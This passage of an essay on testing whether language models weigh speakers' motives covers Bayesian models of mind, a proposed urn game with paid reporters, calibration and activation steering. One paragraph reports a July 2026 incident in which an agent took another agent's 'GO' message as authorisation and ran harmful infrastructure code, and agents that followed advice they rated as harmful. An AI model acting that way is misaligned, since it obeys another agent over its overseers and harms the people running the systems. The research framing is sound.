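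Language models are sometimes closer to the ideal than to people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) covers problems in which two causes can produce the same event, like the rain and the sprinkler. People often explain away too little. Most language models explained away more strongly than people did, and chain of thought strengthened the effect in many of them. Dettki found the same for 24 of 30 models. A bonus weakens a recommendation by explaining it away, so these models might also discount paid advice more than people do. The vignette results can't show whether they do, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the discount.

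The standard for a language model should depend on what it is used for. A researcher who uses language models in place of survey participants needs them to share people's biases, so Gemma's charitable judgments of whistleblowers would be a fault there even if they were correct. An agent that spends your money should do better than you would, but a large disagreement between it and careful people is still worth investigating, because the rational model may have left something out.

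### The dispute over Bayesian models of mind

Psychologists have argued for years about what a good fit between people and a Bayesian model proves. *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (Matt Jones and Bradley Love, 2011) criticised researchers who explain behaviour by showing that it is optimal, but who say little about the mental processes that produce it and seldom measure the environment in which it is supposed to be optimal. The paper compared this approach to behaviourism, which also tried to explain behaviour without mental processes. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, 2012) argued that researchers can adjust the priors, likelihoods and utilities until almost any behaviour looks rational, and that simpler theories usually predict the data just as well.

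Nick Chater and five colleagues replied to Jones and Love that hardly anyone held the extreme view they attacked. Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis that Bayesian researchers rarely claim that people are optimal or that the brain carries out the calculations in their models. These researchers use the models to understand the problems a mind has to solve and why certain solutions make sense. Bowers and Davis answered that many published papers appear to make the stronger claims. Griffiths is a co-author of both replies, of the rational vigilance model and of the study by Wu and colleagues.

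The shared-reward experiment partly answers Bowers and Davis's criticism for people, because the simple rule that had matched the Bayesian model did worse in that experiment. Their criticism still applies to language models, as does Jones and Love's point about the environment. The benchmark assumes that rewards are independent, but nobody seems to have measured how often a real card with a large referral bonus is a bad one.

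David Marr distinguished what a system computes from how it computes it. His example was a cash register, which adds up prices. One register might use decimal digits and another binary, and you couldn't tell which was which from the totals. Similarly, a language model's ratings can show that it answers roughly as a vigilant listener would in a certain range of cases, but they can't show that it considers what the speaker wants. Wu and colleagues' remark about the computations underlying vigilance is defensible if it refers only to what is computed.

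Much of this dispute doesn't matter to someone who uses the rational model only to mark answers, because they can mark an answer without knowing how the language model reached it. The procedure matters when you want to predict answers to questions that weren't on the test. A model that subtracts and a model that reasons about speakers can get the same mark on the test but give opposite advice on a new question about a shared bonus.

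### A stronger test

A game with a right answer would avoid several of these problems. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) used two urns, one with mostly red chips and one with mostly blue. The language model gets one chip and judges which urn it came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour, truthfully 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this figure. The model states how reliable it thinks the reporter is, then gives its final probability. Bayes' rule determines how much the report should count at any level of reliability.

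These reporters have no motive to lie, but researchers could easily add one. Suppose that 80% of the chips in the red urn are red, that 80% of those in the blue urn are blue, and that each urn is equally likely. Some reporters earn money if the listener guesses red. They report every red chip correctly, but call half of the blue ones red. To vary competence as well, some reporters have poor eyesight and identify the colour correctly only 75% of the time. For a listener who knows all this and hasn't drawn a chip, the right probabilities for the red urn are:

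| Reporter | After hearing "red" | After hearing "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Good eyesight, no payment | 80% | 20% |
| Good eyesight, paid if you guess red | 60% | 20% |
| Poor eyesight, no payment | 65% | 35% |
| Poor eyesight, paid if you guess red | 55% | 35% |

Paying a reporter to say "red" makes that report less credible but leaves "blue" as credible as before, because the reporter loses money by saying "blue". Poor eyesight makes both reports less credible. A language model that trusted paid reporters less whatever they said would trust "blue" too little, so the game can distinguish vigilance about motives from general distrust.

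The researchers could then reverse the incentive and pay the reporter only if the listener guesses correctly. When a reporter with good eyesight says "red", the listener's confidence in red should go back up to 80%, however large the payment. The payment gives no information about the urn, so any rise has to come from greater trust in the reporter. With the shared credit-card bonus, ratings might rise just because half the bonus goes to you.

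The game also lets researchers measure errors in percentage points. If a model gave 60% after the paid reporter with good eyesight said "red" and 40% after "blue", the first answer would be exactly right and the second would be 20 points off. Over many rounds, researchers could also check calibration. Among the rounds where the model gives 60%, the urn should be red about 60% of the time. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a model that always gave 50% would be perfectly calibrated in this game but useless.

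If the prompt states how often each reporter lies, the task is mostly arithmetic. A harder version would mention only the payment and reveal the true colour after each round, so the model would have to learn how much the payment affects the reports. Arnold and colleagues gave this kind of feedback over 12 rounds in a study of prejudice rather than payment. Without feedback, models often gave a reporter a reliability of exactly 0.5, which amounts to ignoring the report. In the most extreme case, a model did this for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When models assessed the reporter, they trusted Black reporters slightly more, so an average of those assessments would have hidden the problem. By the last rounds with feedback, the gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of the five setups tested. A test of vigilance should likewise count the reporters a model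 declines to judge separately from those it distrusts.

A test also needs plenty of honest speakers. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) asks a model to decide whether a source has begun to lie or the world has changed. Telling three models that these two cases were about equally common barely helped honest sources, with score changes between −0.09 and +0.03. A test made up mostly of liars would have missed this weakness. *Resist and Update* (2026) presents the same disagreement twice, once from a reliable user and once as mere pressure. A model can do well on both only by responding to the user's reliability.

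Researchers should measure a model's decisions as well as its ratings, because the two can differ. The agents in *Under the Influence* gave harmful advice low ratings when asked about it, but often followed it anyway. The paper also recounts a security incident in July 2026, in which an OpenAI agent reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code. If asked whether the other agent was trustworthy, it might have answered sensibly and still run the code. In the urn game, researchers could have the model bet on an urn and compare the bet with the probability the model stated.

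None of this would show whether a model uses an opinion of the speaker to reach its answer. To test that, researchers could combine the vignettes with the methods of Wu and Shi, who both read and changed Gemma's internal activity. Adding the average difference between texts about malice and texts about duty raised Gemma's ratings of the wish to harm to the human level. In an earlier version of the experiment, random changes of the same size left Gemma unable to answer with a number. A similar method could raise a model's estimate of a stranger's benevolence without changing the prompt. In the two-card example, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.8 should increase belief in the card by 40 points if there is a bonus of 1, but by only 27 if there is none. Ratings that followed this pattern would be much stronger evidence of reasoning about intent than a correlation of 0.91.

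Such an experiment would be hard to do cleanly. When Wu and Shi increased the wish to harm, Gemma's ratings of self-interest also rose, as did its ratings of concern for others, which were already too high. A change meant to affect benevolence might similarly alter how the model rates everything, including the card. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information the model stores in another form.
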